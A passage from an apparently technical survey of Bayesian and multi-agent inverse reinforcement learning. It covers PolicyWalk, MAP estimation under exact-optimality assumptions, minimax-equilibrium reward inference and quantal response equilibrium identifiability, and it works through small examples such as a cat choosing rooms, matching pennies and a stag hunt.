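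A later test was less favourable to PolicyWalk. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, found that its performance depended most on where the walk started. PolicyWalk did best when it started from Ng and Russell's solution, which it improved consistently but only slightly. It generally did worse when it started from a random draw from the prior. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis report that 10,000 samples were enough for the method to converge, but a walk that has mixed should no longer depend on its starting point, so the sensitivity to the start suggests that at least some of the walks had not mixed.

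### A joint prior on rewards and policies

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also criticised the model, calling the exponential term in the 2007 posterior an ad hoc choice and probably the weakest point of the approach. In their own version, the observer has a joint prior on rewards and policies, which consists of a distribution over reward functions and, for each reward function, a distribution over the policies that an agent with that reward might follow. The posterior probability of a reward takes all of these policies into account, each weighted by how well it explains the behaviour.

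Their main model still uses Boltzmann policies, including the denominator, but the observer no longer has to know β, which now has a gamma prior. To sample from the posterior, their algorithm draws a new reward function and a new β from the priors and computes the resulting policy. It then accepts or rejects the new pair by comparing the probability of the observed actions under that pair with their probability under the current one. In a second model, they also infer the rewards that the agent actually received at each step.

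They tested both models on random problems and random mazes, with 100 runs for each setting. The main model consistently produced better policies than the expert's, even when the expert was nearly optimal. This is possible because the expert knows its reward but makes random errors, which the learner can avoid when it plans for the inferred reward. On average, PolicyWalk, Ng and Russell's linear programme and a game-theoretic method did not improve on the expert. The tests suited the new method, since the simulated experts were Boltzmann-rational and their rewards came from the same family of distributions that the method allows for.

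Giving β a prior does not remove the trade-off between β and the scale of the rewards. If doubling the rewards and halving β leaves every choice probability the same, only the priors can favour one combination over the other. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) fix the scale by requiring the rewards of all states to be non-negative and add up to one, with a Dirichlet prior. The reward function then describes only how a fixed amount of reward is divided among the states, and β alone determines how strongly the expert acts on it. In the left-or-right example, "both" becomes one half on each side, and the observer can no longer confuse it with "neither" because the prior rules "neither" out.

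The same paper extends the model to several experts, or several tasks, whose rewards differ but come from a common distribution that the observer also learns. In tests on random problems with 50 steps of behaviour per task, this multi-task model did better than one that assumed all the demonstrations shared a single reward function. As demonstrations were added, the multi-task model improved while the single-reward model slowly got worse.

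Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf consider the Boltzmann formula itself awkward and hard to justify, and propose an alternative without it. The observer first infers the expert's policy from the actions, without considering rewards. A policy is ε-optimal for a reward function if its value in every state is less than ε below that of the best policy. The observer puts a prior on ε to express how far from optimal the expert's policy might be. For each value of ε, the observer then divides the probability among the reward functions for which the policy is ε-optimal, in proportion to their prior weights.

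For a finite set of reward functions with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that with K sampled policies the expected error in the estimated values is at most (2 + ½√(ln K))/((1 − γ)√K). With γ = 0.9 and 10,000 samples, this is 0.35, when values can range from 0 to 10. The bound does not depend on the number of states, and the rewards do not have to shrink. But the algorithm has to compute the loss of every sampled policy under every reward function in the set, so the set has to be small or itself a sample. In a five-state test problem, this approach needed far fewer samples than the Boltzmann version when the demonstrations were long.

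The two models can lead to different conclusions from the same behaviour. Suppose the observer in the left-or-right example has seen so many lefts that the policy is known with certainty. Going left is exactly optimal under "left only", "both" and "neither", and it loses 0.9 under "right only". With an exponential prior on ε that puts probability 0.83 on values below 0.9, the posterior is 0.32 for each of the first three reward functions and 0.04 for "right only". Further lefts do not change it. Under the Boltzmann model, "left only" would by then have almost all the probability, because an indifferent expert in that model tosses a fair coin each time and is very unlikely to produce a long run of lefts. If indifferent experts may have habits, the run of lefts is no evidence against indifference. If the prior on ε allows only values close to zero, the posterior is confined to the reward functions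 under which the policy is exactly optimal, in the same proportions as in the prior.

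## Players who are exactly optimal and the single most probable reward

If an expert never makes a mistake, the observer can rule out every reward function under which any observed action would be a mistake. The likelihood is 1 for the remaining reward functions and 0 for the rest. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (Qiao and Beling, 2011) makes this assumption for a single agent, and Lin and colleagues make it for zero-sum games. In both cases, the observer can find the MAP estimate by solving a standard optimisation problem, without a random walk. However, the observed behaviour is often only barely optimal under that estimate.

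### One agent who never errs

Qiao and Beling give an observed action a in state s the probability

p(a | s, r) = 1 if Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, a′) for every action a′, and 0 otherwise

They first suppose that the observer knows the expert's action in every state. Ng and Russell had shown that such a policy π is optimal exactly when

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a

Here P_π contains the transition probabilities under π, and P_a contains those for an agent that always takes action a. The inverse matrix turns rewards into state values, as in the previous section, and the difference in front of it compares the next-state probabilities under π with those under a. For the cat that crosses from the hall and stays in the kitchen, the inequalities reduce to R(kitchen) ≥ R(hall).

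Because the inequalities are linear, the average of any two reward functions that satisfy them satisfies them too, so the remaining reward functions form a convex set. Qiao and Beling put a Gaussian prior on the rewards, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Bayes' rule cuts off the part of the Gaussian that lies outside the set and keeps its shape inside. The MAP estimate is the highest point of what is left, which the observer finds by solving

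minimise ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ), subject to the inequalities above

This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently. Its solution is the reward function closest to the prior mean among those that make the behaviour optimal, with distance measured relative to the prior's uncertainty.

Suppose the prior treats the rewards of the cat's two rooms as independent, each with a variance of 1. If the prior mean is 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall, it already satisfies the inequality, so the MAP estimate equals the prior mean. If the prior mean is 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the hall, the MAP estimate is the closest permitted point, 0.5 for both, and the observer concludes that the cat is indifferent. If the prior mean is 0 for both, the MAP estimate is also 0 for both.

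The posterior mean does better in the last case. It is 0.56 for the kitchen and −0.56 for the hall, because it averages over all the reward functions that favour the kitchen, while the MAP estimate does worse because the posterior's peak is on the edge of that set. Choi and Kim's objection to the posterior mean does not apply with a 0/1 likelihood, because the reward functions that the likelihood allows form a convex set, which contains their average. Ramachandran and Amir's worry about several peaks does not apply either, because a Gaussian cut off by linear inequalities has only one.

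The 0/1 likelihood also assigns zero probability to any suboptimal action. If the cat crosses from the hall to the kitchen a hundred times and stays in the hall once, both actions must be optimal, so only reward functions that value the two rooms equally remain. Under a Boltzmann model, the same record would be strong evidence that the cat prefers the kitchen.

When two actions tie, Qiao and Beling's formula gives each of them probability 1, so the probabilities add up to 2. An expert who broke ties at random would take each action half the time. Correcting the formula to use 1/2 does not change the posterior distribution under a Gaussian prior, because ties have probability zero, but it matters when the MAP estimate is a reward that makes actions tie. For example, if two actions tie in each of ten states, an expert who breaks ties at random would produce a given policy with probability 1/1,024,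 while the formula gives that policy probability 1.

For noisy or incomplete behaviour, Qiao and Beling propose a second model. If the expert prefers action u to action v, the likelihood is

Φ((Q(s, u) − Q(s, v)) / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the amount of noise. A larger gap makes the observed preference likelier, which pulls the estimate away from a tie. With σ = 1, a zero prior mean and one observed preference in each room, the MAP estimate for the cat is about 0.54 for the kitchen and −0.54 for the hall. Finding it is still a convex problem, though no longer a quadratic one.

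### Earlier algorithms as MAP estimates

Choi and Kim argue that many IRL algorithms compute MAP estimates, even if their inventors never mentioned a prior. For each algorithm, they write the likelihood as proportional to exp(βf), where f is the algorithm's measure of how well a reward function fits the behaviour. The prior represents whatever criterion the algorithm uses to favour some reward functions over others. They recover five earlier algorithms this way, four of them with a uniform prior.

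One of the five is Ng and Russell's method for recorded trajectories, in which f is the value of the expert's trajectories under a reward function minus the best value any policy could earn under it. For an optimal expert with a fully known policy, f is never above zero, and it equals zero for the all-zero reward. A uniform prior therefore cannot distinguish the all-zero reward from the others that fit perfectly.

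Ramachandran and Amir had already made a similar claim, that Ng and Russell's algorithm for a fully known optimal policy returns the MAP estimate under their model with a Laplace prior. The algorithm adds up the gaps between the observed action and the next best one in each state, then subtracts λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that this penalty favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. The logarithm of a Laplace prior is −Σ|r|/2σ plus a constant, so the penalty matches the prior exactly when λ = 1/(2σ).

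Ramachandran and Amir give no proof for the measure of fit, and the answer in the cat's house example differs for each version of their likelihood. In this example, β = 2 and σ = 1, so λ = 0.5, and no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value.

- Ng and Russell's algorithm maximises 1.8 × (R(kitchen) − R(hall)) minus the penalty. It still chooses 1 for the kitchen and −1 for the hall.
- The 2007 likelihood, taken literally without its denominators, rewards high Q*-values and ignores the gaps between actions. It leads to 1 for both rooms.
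- With the denominators restored, the fit improves less and less as the gap grows. The best gap between the rooms is about 1, and the prior does not determine how to divide it between a liking for the kitchen and a dislike of the hall.

An exact match would require the log-likelihood to grow in proportion to the gap. Choi and Kim's broader definition of the likelihood allows this, but the Boltzmann formula does not.

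Choi and Kim find the MAP estimate by gradient ascent. Each step requires the optimal policy for the current reward function, so their algorithm stores every policy it has found together with the set of reward functions for which that policy is optimal. If the next reward function is in a stored set, the algorithm can reuse that set's policy instead of computing a new one. In the five-state example from the previous section, where the posterior mean led to a wrong policy, the MAP estimate led to the right one with either prior.

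They also compared the two estimates in grid worlds with 24 × 24 and 32 × 32 squares, using ten trajectories of 50 steps. With the Boltzmann likelihood and the true Gaussian prior, the value that the learned policy lost was:

| Grid and number of reward parameters | Posterior mean | MAP estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24, 36 parameters | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| 24 × 24, 144 parameters | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 32 × 32, 64 parameters | 0.50 | 0.41 |
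| 32 × 32, 256 parameters | 0.90 | 0.77 |

With a uniform prior, the MAP estimates were further from the true rewards than the estimated posterior means in all four settings, but led to better policies in three of them. These results do not show that the exact posterior mean is worse, because Choi and Kim estimated it by sampling, and some of the estimate's loss may come from a walk that had not mixed. The theorem that favours the posterior mean also requires a correct model of the expert, and their experts did not make the Boltzmann errors that the model assumes.

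### Two players at a minimax equilibrium

Lin and colleagues assume that two players follow a minimax bipolicy for the true reward function. If there is more than one, the players pick one uniformly at random. The observer knows the whole bipolicy π, including the probabilities in any mixed strategies. Let K(r) be the number of minimax bipolicies for the reward function r. The likelihood is then

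p(π | r) = 1/K(r) if π is a minimax bipolicy for r, and 0 otherwise

They also assume that the minimax bipolicy is unique for every reward function of interest, so K(r) = 1. With a Gaussian prior, the MAP estimate is again the permitted reward function closest to the prior mean.

To compute it, the observer has to express "π is a minimax bipolicy for r" as a condition on r. This looks hard, because the value of a zero-sum game is the maximum of a minimum and is not linear in the payoffs. But the observer already knows π, so there is nothing left to maximise or minimise. By the minimax theorem and Shapley's theorem, π is a minimax bipolicy if and only if, in every state s,

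Q_π(s)ᵀ π¹(s) ≥ V_π(s)

Q_π(s) π²(s) ≤ V_π(s)

Each line stands for one inequality per action. These inequalities are the column and row checks for an equilibrium from the background section, applied to the Q-values. Checking single actions is enough because the value of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the values of its actions.

Both Q_π and V_π depend on the reward, so the next step is to write them in terms of r. Suppose there are N states and M actions for each player. The list r then has NM² entries, one for each state and pair of actions. Three matrices do the bookkeeping:

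- B_π takes a list with one entry for each state and pair of actions, and averages it over the actions that the players choose under π. The result has one entry per state.
- P contains the probability of each next state after each state and pair of actions.
- G_π = B_π P contains the probabilities of moving from state to state under π.

In this notation the Bellman equation is V_π = B_π r + γG_π V_π, and solving it for V_π gives

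V_π = (I − γG_π)⁻¹ B_π r

Substituting this into Q_π = r + γP V_π gives

Q_π = D_π r, where D_π = I + γP(I − γG_π)⁻¹ B_π

The matrix D_π depends on the bipolicy and the transition probabilities but not on the reward, so every Q-value is linear in r. The state values are averages of the Q-values, V_π = B_π Q_π.

Now let B(i, π²) be the averaging matrix when player 1 always takes action i and player 2 keeps to π², and let B(π¹, j) be the one when player 2 always takes action j. Since the Q-values assume that both players return to π after the current step, comparing these averages tests a single deviation in each state separately. The inequalities become B(i, π²)Q_π ≤ B_π Q_π and B(π¹, j)Q_π ≥ B_π Q_π. Replacing Q_π with D_π r gives the final program:

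minimise ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

subject to (B(i, π²) − B_π) D_π r ≤ 0 for every action i of player 1

and (B(π¹, j) − B_π) D_π r ≥ 0 for every action j of player 2

There are 2MN inequalities. The last line of the program is misprinted in the longer paper but correct in *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014). The inverse problem needs only one matrix inversion and one quadratic program, whereas computing the equilibrium of a known stochastic game requires repeatedly solving a matrix game in every state.

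If the reward depends only on the state, a deviation cannot change the immediate reward, so r(s) appears on both sides of each inequality and cancels. What remains is a comparison of where the actions lead:

(G_π − G(i, π²))(I − γG_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action i of player 1

(G_π − G(π¹, j))(I − γG_π)⁻¹ r ≤ 0 for every action j of player 2

Here G(i, π²) and G(π¹, j) are the transition matrices for the same deviations as before. This version has only N unknown rewards. Its first line has the same form as Qiao and Beling's single-agent condition, with player 2's policy built into the transition probabilities. The second line has no counterpart in the single-agent condition.

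### Both players mix half and half

The smallest example with mixed strategies has one state, two actions for each player and no future. Player 1 chooses a row and receives the payoffs

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | a | b |
| **Row 2** | c | d |

The observer knows that both players choose each action with probability one half. The value of the game is then the average of the four payoffs. Against player 2's strategy, row 1 earns (a + b)/2 and row 2 earns (c + d)/2. Neither may exceed the value, but their average equals the value, so both must equal it. Hence a + b = c + d. The same argument for the columns gives a + c = b + d. Together these two equations mean

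a = d and b = c

So the inequalities of the general program have become equations. Suppose the prior mean is a = 1, b = −1, c = 0 and d = 0, and the prior treats the four payoffs as independent with equal variance. The closest permitted point replaces a and d by their average and b and c by theirs:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Row 2** | −0.5 | 0.5 |

This is matching pennies with a stake of half a penny, where player 1 wants to match. With a prior mean of −1, 1, 0 and 0, player 1 would have wanted a mismatch.

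Only the second equation, which comes from player 2's side of the problem, moves the estimate away from the prior mean here. In their companion paper on soccer, Lin and colleagues extend Qiao and Beling's method to rewards that depend on actions, so that an observer can treat player 2 as part of player 1's environment. Such an observer uses only the first equation, a + b = c + d. The prior mean already satisfies it, since both sides are zero, so the observer's estimate stays there. But in the game that the prior mean describes, column 2 gives player 2 a smaller average loss than column 1 when player 1 mixes evenly, and a rational player 2 would never mix. The observer misses this by leaving out the second equation.

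If the prior mean is zero, the closest permitted point sets all four payoffs to zero. An observer who watches two people play matching pennies perfectly therefore concludes that neither player can win or lose anything.

### Zero rewards and ties

In every game, each inequality has zero on its right-hand side, so the all-zero reward satisfies all of them, as does any positive multiple of a permitted reward function. If the prior mean is zero, the MAP estimate is therefore also zero, whatever the players did and whatever covariance the observer chose. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem in their soccer tests by using non-zero prior means.

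Qiao and Beling note that zero is a trivial solution, and their final program uses strict inequalities, which exclude it. But the problem then has no solution when the prior mean is zero. For the cat, rewards of 0.01 for the kitchen and −0.01 for the hall are closer to the prior mean than 0.1 and −0.1, and 0.001 and −0.001 are closer still.

A non-zero prior mean can still lead to ties. If the prior mean violates one of the inequalities, the closest permitted point lies on the boundary of the permitted set, where at least one inequality holds with equality. If that inequality concerns an action a player never used, the action would have been just as good as the ones the player did use.

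Suppose both players in the two-by-two game always choose their first action. The observer learns that b ≥ a ≥ c. If the prior mean is a = 0, b = 2, c = 1 and d = 0, again with equal and independent uncertainty, the MAP estimate is

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0.5 | 2 |
| **Row 2** | 0.5 | 0 |

In this game, player 1 can secure the value of 0.5 by choosing row 1 with any probability from one quarter to one. Lin and colleagues assumed a unique minimax bipolicy, but the game their program returned has infinitely many. An apprentice who solved this game might choose row 1 only a quarter of the time, even though the expert always chose it.

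The payoff d keeps its prior value because the players reach that cell only if both deviate, and an equilibrium rules out only deviations by one player. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024) use a two-player coordination game in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to show that such unconstrained payoffs can change which other equilibria a game has.

The program omits the conditions that make an equilibrium unique. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) gives exact conditions for a zero-sum matrix game to have a given pair of strategies as its only equilibrium. Every action a player uses must earn exactly the value of the game against the opponent's strategy, and every unused action must be strictly worse for that player. In addition, a matrix made from the payoffs of the actions in use, with an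 extra row and column of ones and minus ones, must be invertible. In the half-and-half game, the determinant of this matrix is 2(a − b), so the equilibrium is unique unless all four payoffs are equal. The MAP estimate of 0.5 and −0.5 meets this condition, but the all-zero estimate does not.

The matrix can be invertible only if it is square, so both players must use the same number of actions. If player 1 always chooses row 1 while player 2 mixes, no payoffs make that pair of strategies the unique equilibrium. Lin and colleagues' program would still return a reward function for that pair.

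Wu and colleagues study a designer, or an attacker, who wants to change an existing game as little as possible so that a chosen bipolicy becomes its only equilibrium. Mathematically this is close to the MAP problem, with the existing game in place of the prior mean and the size of the changes in place of the distance from it. The first of their two repairs is a margin, which requires every unused action to be worse by at least some small amount ι. In the example with the tie, a margin of 0.1 changes the two payoffs of 0.5 to 0.55 for row 1 and 0.45 for row 2, which makes the equilibrium unique. A margin also excludes the all-zero reward whenever some action goes unused. But if the prior mean is zero, the margin sets the scale of the estimated rewards, and the behaviour gives no reason to prefer a margin of 0.1 to one of 10.

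A margin has no effect in the half-and-half game because the players use every action. Wu and colleagues handle such cases by adding a small random multiple of a special game whose only equilibrium is the required strategies. When both players mix half and half, the special game is matching pennies, and the multiplier can be positive or negative. If the payoffs start at zero, this repair produces a game with the right equilibrium, but the multiplier's random sign determines which player wants to match. That doesn't matter to a designer who only needs the players to behave in a certain way, but an observer can't use the repaired game to learn what the players want.

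*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) instead picks the permitted reward function that most widely separates the demonstrators' policy from a baseline policy known, or assumed, to be much worse. The baseline is extra information, just as a non-zero prior mean is.

### Conditioning on an exact mixed strategy

The half-and-half example also shows a problem with using Bayes' rule. Four payoffs form a four-dimensional space, but the games with a = d and b = c form a two-dimensional plane in it, which has probability zero under a Gaussian prior. The games that fit the observed play also have probability zero whenever a player mixes, because every action in use must earn exactly the same payoff. Bayes' rule then requires dividing zero by zero.

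Lin and colleagues in effect choose the point on the plane with the highest prior density. That is a natural rule, but it is not what Bayes' rule gives for an observer who knows the mixed strategies almost exactly. Suppose the observer knows only that each player's probability of choosing the first action is within a tiny distance of one half. The compatible games then form a thin layer around the plane, and the layer is not equally thick everywhere. Let x be the payoff for a match (a and d) and y the payoff for a mismatch (b and c). If the stakes x − y are large, a small change in one payoff barely moves the equilibrium. If they are close to zero, the same change moves it a long way. The thickness of the layer is proportional to the size of x − y in each of two directions, so the posterior density along the plane is proportional to

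prior density × (x − y)²

With the prior mean of 1, −1, 0 and 0 and variances of 1, this density is highest at x = 1 and y = −1, which is matching pennies for a full penny rather than half a penny. A second peak, about 18 times lower, is at x = −0.5 and y = 0.5, where the players' aims are reversed. With a zero prior mean, the two peaks are equally high, one at about x = 0.71 and y = −0.71 and the other at about x = −0.71 and y = 0.71. The all-zero game, which the quadratic program returns in that case, has a posterior density of zero.

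The all-zero answer comes from the program's rule, not from the evidence. An observer who conditions on nearly exact strategies would conclude that the players probably have something at stake, but would not know which of them wants to match. A single estimate cannot represent that conclusion, and Ramachandran and Amir's objection about posteriors with several peaks applies after all.

Lin and colleagues make a related error in the likelihood for games with more than one equilibrium. They write that such games have a countable number of minimax bipolicies, in which case K(r) could be the number of them. But if two strategies each guarantee player 1 the value of the game, any mixture of them does too, because the conditions are linear in the strategy. The optimal strategies therefore form a convex set, so a player has either one or uncountably many, as in the game with the tie, where they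 range from one quarter to one. The players could still choose uniformly from such a range, but the observer would need a probability density over it instead of a list of equal probabilities. Assuming a unique equilibrium avoids this calculation, as long as the estimated reward does not produce a tie.

### Estimating strategies from a record of play

Lin and colleagues acknowledge a further limitation, which is that an observer usually sees the players' actions, not their strategies. If a single agent follows a deterministic policy, one visit to a state reveals what it does there, but no finite record of actions determines the exact probabilities in a mixed strategy.

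Suppose two people play matching pennies a hundred times. Player 1 shows heads 54 times and player 2 shows heads 48 times. An observer who takes these frequencies as the players' strategies will look for a game in which 0.54 and 0.48 are equilibrium probabilities. In matching pennies both probabilities are 0.5, so the observer gives it a likelihood of zero. The likelihood would be above zero only if both players showed heads exactly fifty times, which happens with probability 0.006. An exactly even split becomes even less likely with more rounds, so the observer becomes more likely to rule out the true game.

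The estimate is affected much less than the posterior, which gives zero weight to a game that fits the record almost perfectly. With the same prior mean of 1, −1, 0 and 0, the program returns payoffs of about 0.44, −0.40, −0.51 and 0.47, close to the 0.5 and −0.5 it would return for exact halves.

Lin and colleagues conclude that in games the strategies should be latent variables, unseen quantities that depend on the reward and determine how likely each action is. The 200 observed coin choices are then only about 1.5 times as likely under a game with equilibrium probabilities of 0.54 and 0.48 as under matching pennies, so the true game remains plausible. However, the observer has to compute an equilibrium for every candidate reward function, and equilibrium probabilities are not linear in the payoffs, so the convex quadratic program, the main benefit of assuming exact optimality, is no longer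 available. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) instead treats the observed strategies as a quantal response equilibrium, in which both players make errors.

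## Players who respond noisily and rewards inferred without a prior

In *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, Wang and Klabjan (2018) doubt that Go players or sports teams ever find a Nash equilibrium, and they expect real play to be further from one in more complicated games. An observer who assumes exact equilibrium also learns only which actions are worse, not by how much. If players make a mistake less often when it loses them more payoff, the observer can infer the size of the loss from how often they make the mistake. The observer can then write equations for the payoffs and, without choosing a prior, look for conditions under which the equations have a single solution.

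### Quantal response equilibrium

In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), each player is Boltzmann-rational and correctly anticipates how often the other will make each mistake. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the concept in 1995. As *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) explains, they started from a Nash equilibrium and added a random error to the value each player places on each action, so that the player picks whichever action looks best after the error is added. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities follow the exponential formula.

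In a one-shot game with payoff matrix A, let p and q be the players' mixed strategies. The list Aq contains what each row earns player 1 on average, and Aᵀp contains what each column costs player 2. The pair (p, q) is a QRE if

p_i = exp(η(Aq)_i) / Σ_k exp(η(Aq)_k)

q_j = exp(−η(Aᵀp)_j) / Σ_k exp(−η(Aᵀp)_k)

Here η is the rationality coefficient, and as it grows the players' strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. A zero-sum game has exactly one QRE for each η, because the QRE is the solution of

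max_p min_q pᵀAq + H(p)/η − H(q)/η

where H(p) = −Σ p_i log p_i is the entropy of a strategy, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The entropy terms break any tie between strategies.

Computing p and q from A means solving both lines of the definition at once, since each player's probabilities depend on the other's. The observer has the easier task of going from p and q to A. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao and colleagues divide each probability by that of the player's first action, which cancels the denominators, and then take logarithms:

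(Aq)_i − (Aq)_1 = (1/η) log(p_i/p_1)

(Aᵀp)_j − (Aᵀp)_1 = −(1/η) log(q_j/q_1)

For an observer who knows p, q and η, these equations are linear in the payoffs and give the size of the gap in expected payoff between any two of a player's actions. If η = 1 and player 1 chooses row 1 ninety-nine times as often as row 2, then row 2 is worse by log 99, or about 4.6. The all-zero game, which satisfied every constraint in the minimax program, now fits only players who use all their actions equally often.

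### Two equations for four payoffs

In a game with two actions each, let player 1 receive a or b in row 1 and c or d in row 2. The observer knows that η = 1, that player 1 chooses row 1 with probability 0.6 and that player 2 chooses column 1 with probability 0.3. The equations are

0.3(a − c) + 0.7(b − d) = log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

0.6(a − b) + 0.4(c − d) = log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85

Row 1 is worth 0.41 more to player 1 on average than row 2, and player 2 loses 0.85 more on average with column 1 than with column 2. If the observer also knows that b and c are zero, a is about 1.44 and d is about 0.04. Without that knowledge, many other games fit equally well. The table shows three of them. For each, it gives the probability that player 1 would choose row 1 in two new situations: if both players were exactly optimal, and if player 1 still had η = 1 but player 2 chose a column by tossing a fair coin.

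| Game | a | b | c | d | Row 1 if both play exactly | Row 1 against a coin tosser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b and c are zero | 1.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| a and d are zero | 0 | 4.16 | 8.36 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| smallest sum of squares | 0.63 | −0.22 | 0.22 | −0.62 | 1 | 0.60 |

An apprentice who learned the first game and played it perfectly would choose row 1 about one time in forty, while one who did the same with the third would always choose it.

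The shortage of equations gets worse in larger games. With m actions for player 1 and n for player 2, there are m + n − 2 equations for mn payoffs, so a game with ten actions per player has 18 equations for 100 payoffs. Freihaut and Ramponi attribute the problem to the fact that rewards depend on pairs of actions, while each player's strategy gives probabilities only for that player's own actions. The equations determine an action's average payoff against the opponent's strategy, but not its payoff against each of the opponent's actions.

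### Conditions for a unique solution

To reduce the number of unknowns, Liao and colleagues assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of d known features, A(i, j) = φ(i, j)·θ. The observer knows the features φ and has to find the weights θ. Substituting this into the equations gives a linear system

Xθ = y

where X contains differences between average features and y contains the logarithms divided by η. The weights are unique if and only if X has rank d. This requires d to be at most m + n − 2, and it requires the players' strategies to make the equations independent.

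Setting b and c to zero in the example is equivalent to using two features, one for each diagonal payoff. The equations then have a unique solution unless p_1 = q_1. Matching pennies fails the condition even when the stake is the only unknown, because both players choose each action with probability 1/2 at every stake and every level of noise.

Freihaut and Ramponi consider restricting the reward to the sum of one term for player 1's action and another for player 2's. In zero-sum games, the QRE then determines the rewards up to an additive constant. In the 2×2 example, player 1's payoff is 0.41 higher in row 1 than in row 2, whichever column player 2 chooses, and 0.85 higher in column 1 than in column 2, whichever row player 1 chooses. Apart from the constant, an m × n payoff matrix of this form has m + n − 2 unknowns, the same as the number of equations. But in a one-shot game of this kind,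 neither player's best action depends on what the other does, so the restriction excludes games like matching pennies.

If the rank condition holds, Liao and colleagues estimate the strategies from the observed frequencies and then solve the equations by least squares. With N rounds of play, they prove that the squared error in the payoff matrix is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of the order

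(m² + n² + (m + n) log(1/δ)) / N

Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore halves the bound on the error, but the constant that this rate leaves out can be large. If player 1 had chosen row 1 in 62 rounds out of 100 instead of 60, then in the first row of the table a would be 1.27 instead of 1.44, and d would be −0.15 instead of 0.04. Chance could easily produce this two-round difference, which reverses the sign of d.

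If the rank condition fails, they report a confidence set instead of a single estimate. It contains every θ that satisfies

‖X̂θ − ŷ‖² ≤ κ and ‖θ‖² ≤ M

where X̂ and ŷ come from the observed frequencies. The threshold κ allows for sampling error and shrinks in proportion to 1/N. With a suitable threshold, the set contains all the feasible weights with high probability and closes in on them at a rate of 1/√N. The bound M is necessary because the solutions of the equations would otherwise stretch to infinity.

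The right threshold depends on the probability of the rarest action, since a small error in a small probability causes a large error in its logarithm. Freihaut and Ramponi find the same weakness in their bound on the number of samples needed to recover the feasible rewards of a stochastic game to within ε. For two players it grows in proportion to

|S||A||B| / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε² Δ⁴)

where |S| is the number of states, |A| and |B| are the numbers of actions, and Δ is the smallest probability of any action. Halving Δ raises the bound sixteenfold. Nearly rational players almost never take very bad actions, so they provide little evidence of how bad those actions are.

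### Feasible rewards in other games

Outside zero-sum games, the observer has to infer a separate reward function for each player. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) defines the exact version of this problem as finding an inverse Nash equilibrium, meaning payoff functions for which the observed strategies are a Nash equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi study the set of all such payoff functions and use a stag hunt to show how noise narrows that set.

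In the paper's game, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Each receives A = 3 if both choose stag and D = 1 if both choose hare. If they choose differently, the one who chose hare receives B = 0 and the other receives C = 0. With rationality coefficients of 0.5 and 1, the hunters choose stag with probabilities of about 0.78 and 0.89. An observer who knows these numbers, and knows that the payoffs are symmetric, can write one equation for each hunter and solve the pair to get A − B ≈ 3 and D − C ≈ 1. (The paper prints the first difference with the wrong sign.) The four payoffs remain unknown, but the observer can rule out games in which hunting hare together is not an equilibrium. Seeing the hunters choose stag every time would not have ruled out such games.

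The example requires the hunters to be unequally rational. With equal coefficients, they would choose stag equally often, and the two equations would be the same. Freihaut and Ramponi also adopt the QRE because they take it to be unique. It is unique in zero-sum games but not in every stag hunt. If both hunters had a coefficient of 5, this game would have one QRE in which they almost always choose stag and another in which they almost always choose hare.

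### Games with several steps

The same equations apply to each state of a stochastic game, with Q-values in place of payoffs. Liao and colleagues consider games with a fixed number of steps, in which the rewards can change from one step to the next, and work backwards from the last step:

1. Estimate both players' strategies in each state from the observed frequencies.
2. Solve the equations for the weights that give the Q-values.
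3. Use the Q-values and strategies to compute the value of each state, including the entropy terms.
4. Estimate the transition probabilities from the record by ridge regression, a form of least squares that favours small coefficients.
5. Subtract the discounted expected value of the next state from each Q-value, which leaves the reward.

The reward at a step is unique if the rank condition holds at that step and all later ones. Errors in the estimated rewards again shrink at a rate of about 1/√T for T recorded games, if the players have some minimum chance of visiting every state at every step. In a second version, Liao and colleagues replace the frequencies with a parametric model of the strategies, fitted by maximum likelihood. The observer can then learn about rarely visited states from common ones, and the guarantee covers the average error over the states the players visit.

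Tests of the methods used simulated players with a known η of 0.5. In one-shot games with four actions for one player, six for the other and two unknown weights, the error in the estimated payoffs fell at close to the predicted rate as N rose from 1,000 to 1,000,000. In a second set of games, where the rank condition failed, the estimated payoffs did not converge to the true ones, but the QRE computed from them converged to the true QRE.

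Liao and colleagues regard the error in the QRE as the most interesting measure because it shows whether the estimated payoffs explain the players' behaviour. But all three games in the table above would have zero error, even though they predict very different play against a coin tosser. Agreement with the observed strategies shows that the method has solved its equations, but not that the payoffs would predict behaviour against a different opponent.

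In stochastic games with four states, five actions per player and six steps, increasing the number of samples N from 10,000 to 100,000 reduced the average error in the QRE from 0.0071 to 0.0024. The average error in the rewards fell only from 2.46 to 1.44, or about 40%, whereas an error proportional to 1/√N would have fallen by nearly 70%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the method reproduces behaviour than that it recovers rewards.

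### An unknown rationality coefficient

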